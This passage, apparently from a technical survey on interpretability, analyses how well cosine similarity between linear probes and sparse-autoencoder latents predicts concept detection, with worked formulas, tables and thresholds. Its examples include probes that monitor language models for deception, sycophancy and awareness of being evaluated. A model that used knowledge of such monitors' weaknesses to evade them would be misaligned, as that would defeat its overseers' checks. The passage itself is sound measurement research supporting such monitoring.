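Sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief, is an example. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user. If no honest reply agreed, $r_+ - r_-$ would be 1, and the difference of means would have a cosine of 0.71 with both sycophancy and agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* deliberately includes honest agreement, which makes up 29% of its negative examples. In this simple model, that raises the cosine with sycophancy to 0.82 and lowers the cosine with agreement to 0.58. A logistic probe can also rely on agreement, to the extent that agreement helps predict the labels.

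The source of the text can also matter. Said and colleagues compared sentiment directions from messages by native Hausa and Yoruba writers with directions from translated English messages. The median cosine was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. Some of this gap is sampling noise, since the directions from human translations were the least consistent with one another.

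Researchers must also decide which tokens to use. The safety study trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. Four used either difference of means or logistic regression, on either the last token or all the relevant tokens. The fifth learned how much weight to give each token. The table gives each probe's AUROC on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data, then on other datasets.

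| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 / 0.696 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.976 / 0.879 |
| Difference of means, all tokens | 1.000 / 0.679 | 0.962 / 0.737 | 0.928 / 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.996 / 0.571 | 0.968 / 0.686 | 0.975 / 0.847 |
| Logistic, all tokens | 1.000 / 0.722 | 0.993 / 0.774 | 0.970 / 0.825 |
| Logistic, learned token weights | 1.000 / 0.685 | 0.996 / 0.755 | 0.974 / 0.861 |

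For deception, both all-token probes had a perfect AUROC on the held-out examples, but steering showed that their directions differed. The study added each direction to the activations of honest transcripts, scaled to twice the gap between the class means, and asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. The difference of means shifted the model's answer by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, while the logistic direction shifted it by only 0.13 times that gap. So a researcher can't tell from a perfect AUROC which of the two directions to compare with the dictionary.

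### Concepts without one direction

Some concepts occupy several dimensions, so no single direction can represent them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that the days of the week form a loop in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and that colours and years form other curved shapes. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday would have a cosine of 0.62. A direction for "weekend" would lie halfway between Saturday and Sunday and have a cosine of 0.90 with each. Any of these would be a reasonable probe direction, but none would represent "day of the week" as a whole.

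The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained spread these shapes over many latents. Among the latents for years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Researchers couldn't tell from decoder cosines which latents belonged to the same shape, so finding one didn't guarantee that the rest would be among its nearest neighbours.

Even for a simple pair of classes, there are several ways to define the direction. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, compared the weights of a linear classifier with a "boundary vector", the direction that best matches the differences within pairs of activations, one from each class, that lie close together across the boundary. In low-dimensional examples, rotating the classifier's weights by a fair amount barely increased its error, while rotating the boundary vector raised its error sharply, so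 the data determined the boundary vector more precisely.

Walker then compared both vectors with the latents of SAEs trained on an image classifier. In the cars and horses example, the latents at layers 6 and 11 were closer to the boundary vector than to the classifier's weight vector. This may be because a boundary vector is built from differences between activations, which makes it more like a pattern than a filter. However, all the cosines were fairly small, so even the boundary vector did not closely match any latent.

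### How a match changes with the probe

Suppose that a latent has a cosine of $a$ with one probe, and that a second probe has a cosine of $b$ with the first. To find the latent's possible cosines with the second probe, scale all three vectors to length 1 and split the latent $d$ and the second probe $w_2$ into a part along the first probe $w_1$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$d = a\,w_1 + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;d', \qquad w_2 = b\,w_1 + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;w'$$

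The remainders $d'$ and $w'$ also have length 1. Because they are at right angles to $w_1$, the inner product is

$$\cos(d, w_2) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;(d' \cdot w')$$

The last factor can be anything from −1 to 1. If $a$ is 0.60 and $b$ is 0.82, the first term is 0.49 and the square root is 0.46, so the latent's cosine with the second probe can range from 0.03 to 0.95. In terms of angles, the latent is 53 degrees from the first probe and the probes are 35 degrees apart, so the latent is between 18 and 88 degrees from the second probe.

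The table shows the range for a latent with a cosine of 0.60 with the first probe.

| Cosine between the probes | Lowest | Remainders unrelated | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (toxicity probes) | −0.62 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 0.37 (halves of the preference data) | −0.52 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.82 (preference runs stopped early) | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The extremes are unlikely in practice, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. The middle column applies when the second probe is the first plus a vector unrelated to the latent. For example, if the added vector is at right angles to the training data and as long as the first probe's weights, the cosine would fall from 0.60 to 0.42.

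The middle column is too pessimistic for two equally noisy probes trained on different samples. If the latent resembles what the probes share and is unrelated to the noise in either, its cosine should be about the same with both. The remainders are then related, because both contain some of the shared direction that the first probe missed. A large change in the cosine would suggest that the probes differ systematically, not just by noise.

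The choice of examples can also change which latent best matches the probe. Suppose the dictionary in the sycophancy example has one latent along $p$ for sycophancy and another along $q$ for agreement. When 29% of the negative examples contain honest agreement, the sycophancy latent has a cosine of 0.82 with the probe and the agreement latent has 0.58. When none do, both have a cosine of 0.71, and a little noise determines which is higher. Independent noise in the probe, by contrast, lowers the cosines of all related latents by roughly the same factor. It is less likely to change the best match when one latent is clearly ahead, but it limits how high any cosine can be, which matters if a match has to exceed a threshold.

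### Relying less on a single probe

One remedy is to average several probes. If two probes have an expected cosine of $\rho$ and differ only by independent noise, two averages of $k$ such probes have a cosine of about

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Said and colleagues use with $k = 2$. For averages of ten toxicity probes, it gives 0.77, compared with 0.25 for single probes. Each average would use 5,000 examples, though, and a single probe trained on all of them might be just as stable. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the probes share, such as a component for agreement.

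The difference of means needs no penalty, starting weights or stopping rule. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it depends only on the centres of the two classes. It was also more stable than probe weights in the refits by Mehrafarin and Konstas. But it estimates the pattern rather than the filter, so switching to it also changes what the comparison measures.

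A probe direction can be stable and still track the wrong property. In one layer of one model, Said and colleagues found that the sentiment directions for Yoruba had an average cosine of 0.94 with one another, but the sentiment direction also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. They avoided such layers by requiring the cosine between sentiment and length to be below 0.15, a sensible check for any confounding property that researchers can label.

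Fixing the penalty, scaling and number of training steps makes a result repeatable and allows a fair comparison between dictionaries, but it doesn't show that those settings are right. Researchers can get a better idea of the uncertainty by trying several penalties that give similar held-out accuracy and reporting the range of cosines.

The most direct check is to vary the sample, the regularization penalty and the negative examples in turn, and see whether the same latent always has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. If it does, the choice of latent is fairly secure, even if the cosine itself varies. If the top latent differs between two halves of the data, there may be too few examples, or the concept may be split among several latents, such as one for lowercase L and one for capital L. If the top latent changes only with the negative examples, the researcher needs to define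 the concept more precisely.

Of these studies of how probe directions vary, only Walker's compared the probes with SAE latents, so it is unclear how often the best-matching latent would change in practice. The check can also give false reassurance if all the probes share the same flaw. For example, an agreement latent could be the best match every time if none of the negative examples contained honest agreement. Testing that latent on honest agreement would reveal the mistake.

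## What does a given cosine say about how well a latent detects the concept?

Even under simple assumptions, a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a probe can have an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.78, depending on how well the probe separates the classes. In real activations, cosine is an even less reliable guide to detection. In the Othello experiment, only 9 of the 180 concepts had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9, although a cosine of 0.6 was thought high enough to make a latent an almost perfect classifier.

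### From an angle to an AUROC

A direction gives every activation a score, the inner product of the two vectors. Suppose that the scores of positive and negative examples are both normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means a distance $g$ apart. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example is then normal with mean $g$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, because the variances of independent quantities add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

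$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show that the formula also holds for classes with different variances if $\sigma^2$ is the average of the two.

The angle affects the gap $g$. Let $\delta$ be the difference of means, and suppose for now that the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction. Along a direction at angle $\theta$ to $\delta$, the class means are $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$ apart, while the spread is still $\sigma$. With no uneven noise to cancel, the best probe points along $\delta$ itself and has an SNR of $z = \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$. Any other direction therefore has

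$$\text{SNR} = z\cos\theta$$

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses the same geometry to explain when a probe works in a new context. In its example, a probe trained to detect shape on red objects separates blue shapes to the extent that the shape directions for the two colours align. If the cosine between those directions is zero, the probe can't separate the blue shapes, and if it is negative, the probe gets them the wrong way round.

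Putting the two formulas together gives a latent's AUROC from its cosine and the probe's AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{latent}} = \Phi\bigl(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}})\bigr)$$

This treats the probe as the best possible one and uses the latent's encoder output before any cutoff.

### Is a cosine of 0.6 enough?

The table applies the formula to three concepts that differ in how well the best probe can detect them. The middle columns give the AUROC of a latent at each cosine.

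| Best probe's SNR ($z$) | Best probe's AUROC | Cosine 0.4 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine needed for an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.36 |

The author's remark is right for a concept with $z = 5$, where a latent with a cosine of 0.6 is nearly as good as the probe, but wrong for one with $z = 1.81$. At $z = 1.81$ the probe itself only just reaches 0.90, the standard the Othello experiment used for a good classifier, so a latent has to point in exactly the same direction as the probe to meet it.

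A latent with a cosine of 0.6 reaches an AUROC of 0.90 only if the probe's AUROC is about 0.98. The Othello report says only that the 180 probes had AUROCs above 0.9, so some may have been below 0.98. If the probe's AUROC were 0.95, the same latent would have an AUROC of 0.84. The best latents for the owner of a piece had similar AUROCs, from 0.83 to 0.86, but the report doesn't give their cosines, so the match may be a coincidence.

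Under these assumptions, AUROC rises with the cosine for any one concept, so the latent with the highest cosine is also the best detector. This doesn't hold across concepts, because a latent with a cosine of 0.4 for an easy concept can be a better detector than one with a cosine of 0.8 for a hard concept.

The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, which is doubtful for latents that respond to only part of a concept. Suppose a direction shifts one fifth of the positive examples by ten standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest. The gap between the class means is then 2, the pooled standard deviation is 3, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68. The true AUROC is 0.60, because the direction ranks the other four fifths no better than chance. The Othello latent that seemed to fire on a column of five white squares had two separate peaks in its scores, so the formula would probably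 be inaccurate for it.

### When the noise is uneven

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which can greatly affect how well a latent detects the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference of means was (1, 0), but correlated noise made (1, −0.9) the best probe, with an SNR of 2.29. The table compares this probe with two directions, one on each side and equally far from it.

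| Direction | Cosine with best probe | AUROC predicted for equal noise | Actual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| (0.19, −1.8) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The last two directions have the same cosine with the probe, so a search by cosine would rank them equally, even though one detects the concept moderately well and the other is barely better than chance.

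A low cosine can be just as misleading, because weights can lower the cosine without affecting detection if they lie along directions in which the activations hardly vary. The effect can be large in trained probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the ordinary cosine between truth probes from different domains was near zero for most pairs. These included the probes for definitional truth ("a triangle has three sides") and empirical truth ("water boils at 100°C at sea level"), yet the definitional probe detected empirical truth with an AUROC of 0.99. A probe trained on sycophantic lying also had an ordinary cosine near zero with the definitional probe, but it detected definitional truth with an AUROC of only 0.60.

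*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared the activations of selected neurons on human-written and AI-written text. For text from Cohere's model, the difference of means had a cosine of only 0.057 with the weights of a trained probe, but a classifier that used only each activation's position along the difference of means was right 91% of the time. If the noise were equal in all directions and the classes were balanced and normal, this cosine and accuracy would together require the probe to have an SNR of about 47, so it would practically never make a mistake. Uneven noise is a far more plausible explanation for the low cosine.

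So it is hard to conclude much when even the highest cosine is low. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) searched Gemma-3-1B for latents close to a probe that distinguishes evaluation from deployment prompts. No latent had a cosine above 0.20 in absolute value, and the study describes the probe direction as predictive but diffuse. The cosines alone can't establish that, though it may be correct, because a latent at 0.20 could in principle detect the difference as well as the probe does. What the latents respond to is better evidence. Those closest to the probe seemed to track digits, capital letters and fragments of other languages. Of the latents whose average firing differed most between the two kinds of prompt, most tracked formatting.

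### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

One remedy is to weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two directions $v$ and $w$ is

$$\cos_M(v, w) = \frac{v^\top M w}{\sqrt{v^\top M v}\,\sqrt{w^\top M w}}$$

where $M$ is a covariance matrix of the activations. If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine.

When $M$ is $C$, the covariance of all the data, the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two directions' scores on the same activations. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses this correlation to check whether refitting a detector of AI-generated images changes what it measures. Across five refits of its main detector, the weighted cosine was 0.989. An ordinary cosine would also have counted differences along directions in which the images hardly vary.

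The link with detection is exact when $M$ is the within-class covariance $\Sigma$. The best probe is $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so $\Sigma w$ in the numerator is just $\delta$, and the formula becomes

$$\cos_\Sigma(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot \delta}{z\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}} = \frac{\text{SNR}(v)}{z}$$

The relation $\text{SNR} = z\cos\theta$ therefore holds for any noise if we replace the ordinary cosine with the weighted one. The two directions with an ordinary cosine of 0.74 in the last table have weighted cosines of 0.44 and 0.05. Multiplying these by 2.29 gives the correct SNRs of 1 and 0.12.

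This version still requires $z$ to turn a cosine into an AUROC. Ying and colleagues find that using $C$ instead largely removes the need. For balanced classes, a direction with an SNR of $s$ has

$$\cos_C(v, w) = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}}$$

When $z$ is large, this is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$, which doesn't depend on $z$. Like AUROC, it levels off as $s$ grows, and the two curves bend in such similar ways that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

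$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.5 + 0.56\,\cos_C$$

For example, an SNR of 1 gives a weighted cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, while the line predicts an AUROC of 0.75. An SNR of 2 gives a weighted cosine of 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.92, while the line predicts 0.90. The true curve flattens near the top because an AUROC can't exceed 1.

For a concept that the best probe detects almost perfectly, an AUROC of 0.90 then corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.67. The weighted cosine for the same AUROC is 0.72 if $z$ is 5 and 0.81 if $z$ is 3, so it still depends on the concept, but much less than the ordinary cosine does.

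### Tests on language-model probes

Ying and colleagues first reported the straight-line relationship in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The study trained logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B for different kinds of truth and lying, and tested each probe on the others' data. It compared each resulting AUROC with the cosine between the tested probe and a probe trained on the target data, weighted by the target data's covariance. A straight-line fit to this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

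The weighted cosine also did well on artificial data with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, most of which carried little variance. Across five distributions, some with heavy tails or skew, its $R^2$ was at least 0.957. The ordinary cosine's $R^2$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

Ying and colleagues repeated the test with more models, layers and concepts. They estimated the covariance and trained the target probe on one half of the target data, then measured AUROC on the other half, so that overfitting wouldn't inflate the agreement.

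| Probes | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gender classification, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |

On general language tasks, including sentiment, topic classification and question answering, the ordinary cosine gave almost no information about how well a probe would transfer. Its better result for gender suggests that it is sometimes useful, but a researcher can't tell in advance when.

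The correlations between dimensions were essential. When Ying and colleagues ignored them and kept only each dimension's variance, $R^2$ on the general language tasks fell from 0.94 to 0.002, so standardising the activations would not have solved the problem.

Their theory also predicts where the straight line breaks down, and they checked four such cases:

- With a difference of means as the target direction instead of a logistic probe, $R^2$ fell to 0.79 on the truthfulness data. A difference of means doesn't cancel noise, so another direction can correlate with it by sharing its noise and not its signal.
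- With the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ in place of $C$, $R^2$ fell to 0.83 on the same data, because AUROC is then an S-shaped function of the cosine.
- In artificial data with $z$ between 0.1 and 2, each concept had its own slope, and a single line for all of them had an $R^2$ of 0.67.
- In artificial data where the share of positive examples ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, $R^2$ was 0.84.

Class imbalance matters most for SAEs, because many concepts people look for are rare in ordinary text. The 4s in the formula for balanced classes come from a factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. With $z = 20$, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a weighted cosine of 0.67 for balanced classes but 0.20 if 1% of examples are positive. Giving both classes equal weight when computing $C$ restores the balanced formula, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

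The true size of $z$ is also in some doubt. Ying and colleagues report values above 20 for every dataset and averages above 100, but they computed these on the same data they used to estimate the means and covariance. For Llama-3.3-70B, that usually meant 2,000 examples or fewer in 8,192 dimensions, where some direction can separate the training examples almost perfectly by chance. They say the probes' AUROC on their own tasks was above 0.95, which requires a $z$ of only 2.3. This is a reason not to rely on the formula alone to convert a weighted cosine into an AUROC, though it doesn't undermine the measured fits.

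### Applying the measure to latents

Both studies compare probes with other probes, so the high $R^2$ values may not hold for SAE latents. Ying and colleagues mention matching latents only as a possible use.

The natural way to apply the measure is to compare a latent's encoder vector $e$ with the probe's weights $w$:

$$\cos_C(e, w) = \frac{e \cdot (C w)}{\sqrt{e^\top C e}\,\sqrt{w^\top C w}}$$

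$Cw$ points along the probe's pattern, which for an optimal probe is the difference of means. The numerator therefore measures how much the latent's encoder output rises when the concept is present, and $\sqrt{e^\top C e}$ measures how much that output varies overall. A latent scores highly if most of its variation follows the probe's score. Once a researcher has estimated $C$ for a layer, the calculation needs only weights and works for every SAE at that layer.

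Decoder vectors need the opposite weighting, because they are patterns and not filters. Two patterns $p_1 = Cw_1$ and $p_2 = Cw_2$ satisfy

$$p_1^\top C^{-1} p_2 = w_1^\top C\, w_2$$

so weighting two patterns by the inverse covariance gives the same result as weighting their filters by the covariance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the inverse version, under the name "whitened cosine", to compare two directions at each layer of a model. The two measures have similar names and can give very different values for the same pair of vectors. The inverse version is also harder to estimate. It gives the most weight to directions with the least variance, and the study had only 600 activations per layer from which to measure them, so it added a small constant to every variance to keep the result stable.

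Computing the weighted cosine requires a large set of activations to estimate $C$ and labelled activations to train the probe. A researcher who has these could instead run the encoder on the labelled activations and measure the latent's AUROC or F1 directly. The weighted cosine is therefore mainly useful when there are many dictionaries to search, and even then it only describes the encoder's output before the activation function determines which latents fire.

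### What a cosine leaves out about firing

A latent fires only if its encoder output exceeds a cutoff that depends on the bias. Neither the ordinary nor the weighted cosine includes the bias. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of examples, noise is equal in all directions, and the probe has $z = 5$. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 to that probe has an SNR of 3, and its encoder output has an AUROC of 0.98. The table shows what happens when only the cutoff changes. The cutoff is in standard deviations above the average for negative examples.

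| Cutoff | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC of firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The direction and its cosine are the same in every row. With the low cutoff, the latent detects nearly all the positive examples, but most of its firings are wrong because negative examples are far more common. With the high cutoff, it is almost always right when it fires but misses five in six positive examples. The middle cutoff is close to the best possible for F1, but the F1 is still only 0.63. A researcher who judged the latent by the AUROC of its encoder output would expect a far better detector.

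When the number of active latents changes, trained SAEs show the same trade-off, both for the first-letter latents that Chanin and colleagues tested and for the artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench*.

In a TopK SAE, the cutoff for firing also depends on the competing latents. Many of the letter latents that Zhang and colleagues examined did not fire because competing latents had larger values.

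Whether a latent fires also depends on the activation's length. An encoder's inner product grows with that length, so a long activation can produce a larger output than a short one that is better aligned with the latent. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested an encoder that scores latents by their cosine with the activation instead. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, were trained on Qwen3-8B activations, and used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch of activations. On eight classification datasets, the average score for detecting a concept with a single latent rose from 0.667 with the inner product to 0.808 with the cosine, while reconstruction stayed about as good. The gain was only 5% to 7% when the largest outputs were selected separately for each activation. The cosine SAEs also learned different vectors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length on a fixed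 latent, but it suggests that ordinary encoders lose a good deal of accuracy because of how they score latents.

Decoder cosines are even less direct evidence of when a latent fires. As a control, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shuffles the decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents. Classifiers that used the five most informative latents for each concept had an accuracy of 0.858 before shuffling and 0.857 after. A decoder search on the shuffled SAE would find the same highest cosine with any probe as before, but the vector would now belong to a latent that fires on something else. This is an extreme case, because training normally keeps a latent's encoder and decoder vectors related, but you can't confirm that relationship from a decoder cosine.

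The cosine between two latents' decoder vectors also doesn't determine how similarly they fire. Suvorikova and colleagues show that latents with identical decoder vectors may never fire together. They also prove that two latents can fire in exactly the same proportions on every input while their decoder vectors are at right angles, even in SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly.

Cosine similarity can rise even as detection gets worse. When *SynthSAEBench* made the strength of each concept vary more between examples, the average cosine between the decoder vectors and the true concept directions rose for every type of SAE tested, while F1 fell. This is probably because strong examples made the directions easier to learn, while weak ones became harder to distinguish from the overlap with other concepts.

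## Where do match thresholds come from, and how do they change which concepts count as present?

Cosine cutoffs in published work range from 0.025 to 0.90. Researchers picked most of these values by inspection or took them from earlier papers, often for some purpose other than deciding whether a dictionary contains a concept.

### Cutoffs in published work

The lowest cutoff, 0.025, comes from the first-letter study, where Chanin and colleagues used it only to screen latents before their ablation tests. They expected almost any value between 0 and 0.05 to work equally well, and chose the middle of that range. They set their other thresholds the same way. For example, they required an absorbing latent's ablation effect to exceed the next latent's by at least 1.0, but thought anything from 0.5 to 3.0 would work. Because the results barely depend on the exact value, 0.025 is a reasonable cutoff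 for screening, but that doesn't mean a latent with a cosine of 0.025 represents the letter.

*SAEBench* (2025) uses a modified absorption score. Ablation stops working in later layers, once the model has moved the first-letter information to another position, so the modified score instead measures how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. The published settings put the cosine cutoff at −1, which excludes nothing, but the score also requires a positive contribution. Because latent activations are never negative, the effective cutoff is zero.

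Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, use two cosine cutoffs for the same first-letter task. They require at least 0.1 when summing the contributions of up to three absorbing latents, and at least 0.025 when looking for one latent that has completely replaced the main ones. They present the 0.1 cutoff as part of the benchmark's scoring rule and give no separate reason for it.

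Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a cutoff of 0.2 in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, which studies another OthelloGPT model. They compared probes for board squares with individual neurons and counted the neurons above the cutoff for each square, but they don't explain why they chose 0.2. For SAE latents, they set cutoffs on detection instead, requiring an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of a square and above 0.8 for whether a piece was safe from being flipped.

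Comparisons between dictionaries use much higher thresholds. Researchers train the same kind of SAE from different random starting points and check which latents reappear. Paulo and Belrose used a cosine threshold of 0.7, as do *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which both cite earlier work for that value. Thresholds are even higher in tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true directions. Bal used 0.90 in the toy network, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report how many true directions have a latent with a cosine above 0.8.

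| Cutoff | Vectors compared | Purpose | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Decoder vector and probe | Screening latents before an ablation test | Middle of a range that worked |
| 0.1 | Decoder vector and probe | Choosing latents whose contributions to add up | Part of a benchmark's rule |
| 0.2 | Neuron and probe | Counting neurons related to a board square | None |
| 0.7 | Decoder vectors of two SAEs | Finding the same latent in both | Earlier papers |
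| 0.8 | Decoder vector and true direction | Testing recovery on artificial data | None |

Only the first two rows compare SAE latents with probes, and the researchers did not use either cutoff to decide whether a dictionary contains a concept.

### Why a cutoff chosen for one use can fail in another

A screening cutoff can be low because a later test removes the bad candidates. Absorbing latents typically have probe cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, so a cutoff of 0.025 keeps them, while 0.1 would exclude some and 0.7 would exclude them all. But 0.025 is too low for a match threshold, because some latent in a large dictionary will practically always exceed it by chance, and every concept would count as present.

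The right screening cutoff also depends on the test that follows. Suppose the main latent for a letter has a decoder cosine of 0.6 with the probe, and 50 unrelated latents fire on the same word, each as strongly as the main one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, their cosines with the probe would typically be about 0.02 in size, half of them positive. The positive ones add up to about 0.42. The negative ones cancel most of this in the reconstruction, but a score that counts only positive contributions omits them. On a word where the main latent falls slightly short, such a score would attribute 41% of the letter's direction to absorption, although no latent had absorbed anything. A cutoff of 0.025 reduces this to 25%, and a cutoff of 0.1 removes nearly all of it. The higher cutoff therefore makes sense for a score that adds up several latents, whereas Chanin and colleagues looked for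 a single dominant one.

High cutoffs suit comparisons with little noise. In a test on artificial data, one of the two vectors is the true direction, so a perfect latent scores 1. When researchers compare two SAEs, both have often been trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. Comparing their decoder vectors also avoids the difference between filters and patterns. A probe, by contrast, may have been trained on only a few hundred labelled examples, so its cosine with a latent can be much lower even if the latent represents the concept just as well.

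### How high can an unrelated latent score?

A match threshold has to be higher than the cosines that unrelated vectors reach by chance. According to *SynthSAEBench*, the squared cosine of two random directions in $D$ dimensions exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(D-1)/2$. When $D$ is large, the cosine itself is close to normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. For Gemma-2-2B, the standard deviation is 1/48, or 0.021. A cutoff of 0.025 is only 1.2 standard deviations above zero, so 11.5% of random vectors pass it, or nearly 1,900 in a dictionary of 16,384.

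The search keeps only the highest cosine, so the best random vector matters more than the typical one. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one random cosine is below $x$, the probability that all $N$ of them are below $x$ is $F(x)^N$. The table lists the average highest cosine calculated from this formula for several models and dictionary sizes.

| Model | Dimensions | Latents | Random vectors above 0.025 | Average best random cosine |
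|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 11.5% | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 11.5% | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 24,576 | 24% | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 5.5% | 0.067 |

The chance floor depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents. Making the dictionary four times larger raises the floor by only 0.007, while GPT-2 Small, which has fewer dimensions than Mistral-7B, has a floor more than twice as high. Dalili and Mahdavi's cutoff of 0.1 for both models is above the floor for Mistral-7B but below it for GPT-2 Small, where about 70 of 24,576 random vectors would pass. Du and colleagues' cutoff of 0.2 is safely above chance, because only about three random vectors in a million would reach it in OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions.

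These floors are probably too low for real dictionaries because they assume that latents and probes point in random directions, whereas activations vary mostly along a few directions. If the vectors were random within a 100-dimensional space, the closest of 16,384 latents to a probe would have a cosine similarity of about 0.39. Bal's results for GPT-2-small also suggest a higher floor, because one latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, with cosines of up to 0.70.

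Measuring the floor is therefore better than calculating it. A researcher can train probes on shuffled labels and record the highest cosine that each reaches with the dictionary. They can also compare the real probe with a random dictionary whose vectors have the same covariance as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues describe how to draw such vectors, although they used them as starting points for training SAEs.

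### How high can a perfect latent score?

Noise in the probe also limits how high a cosine can be. Suppose that several probes for one concept share a direction $u$ of length 1, and that each adds its own noise:

$$w_i = u + n_i$$

Each noise vector has squared length $v$. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so we can treat the noise vectors as being at right angles to $u$ and to one another. The inner product of two probes is then 1, and each probe has length $\sqrt{1+v}$. Their cosine similarity is

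$$\rho = \cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{1}{1+v}$$

A latent that points exactly along $u$ also has an inner product of 1 with each probe, but it has no noise to make it longer. Its cosine with a probe is therefore

$$\cos(u, w_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

The toxicity probes had an average cosine $\rho$ of 0.25 with one another, so the ceiling is 0.5, and a match threshold of 0.7 would reject even a perfect latent for toxicity. In general, a threshold $T$ can accept a perfect latent only if $\rho$ is at least $T^2$, which is 0.49 for a threshold of 0.7 and 0.81 for a threshold of 0.9. An imperfect latent whose cosine with the shared direction is $c$ scores about $c\sqrt{\rho}$.

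To estimate $\rho$, a researcher can train one probe on each half of the labelled data. The probe used for the search is normally trained on all the data, so it is less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula accounts for this by replacing $\rho$ with $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. For the sentiment directions that Said and colleagues computed from halves of their topics, this gives ceilings of 0.92 to 0.96 for English and 0.43 to 0.76 for Yoruba, depending on the model. With a threshold of 0.8, even a dictionary with a perfect sentiment latent for each language would seem to have one only for English.

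The ceiling accounts only for noise that differs between probes. If every probe for sycophancy also responds to agreement, the probes can be very similar to one another even though their shared direction is partly wrong. Overlapping training data also inflates the similarity between probes, which makes the ceiling too high. If the researcher compares decoder vectors with probe weights, even a perfect decoder vector can score well below $\sqrt{\rho}$, because it points along the pattern instead of the filter.

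### Counting concepts at four thresholds

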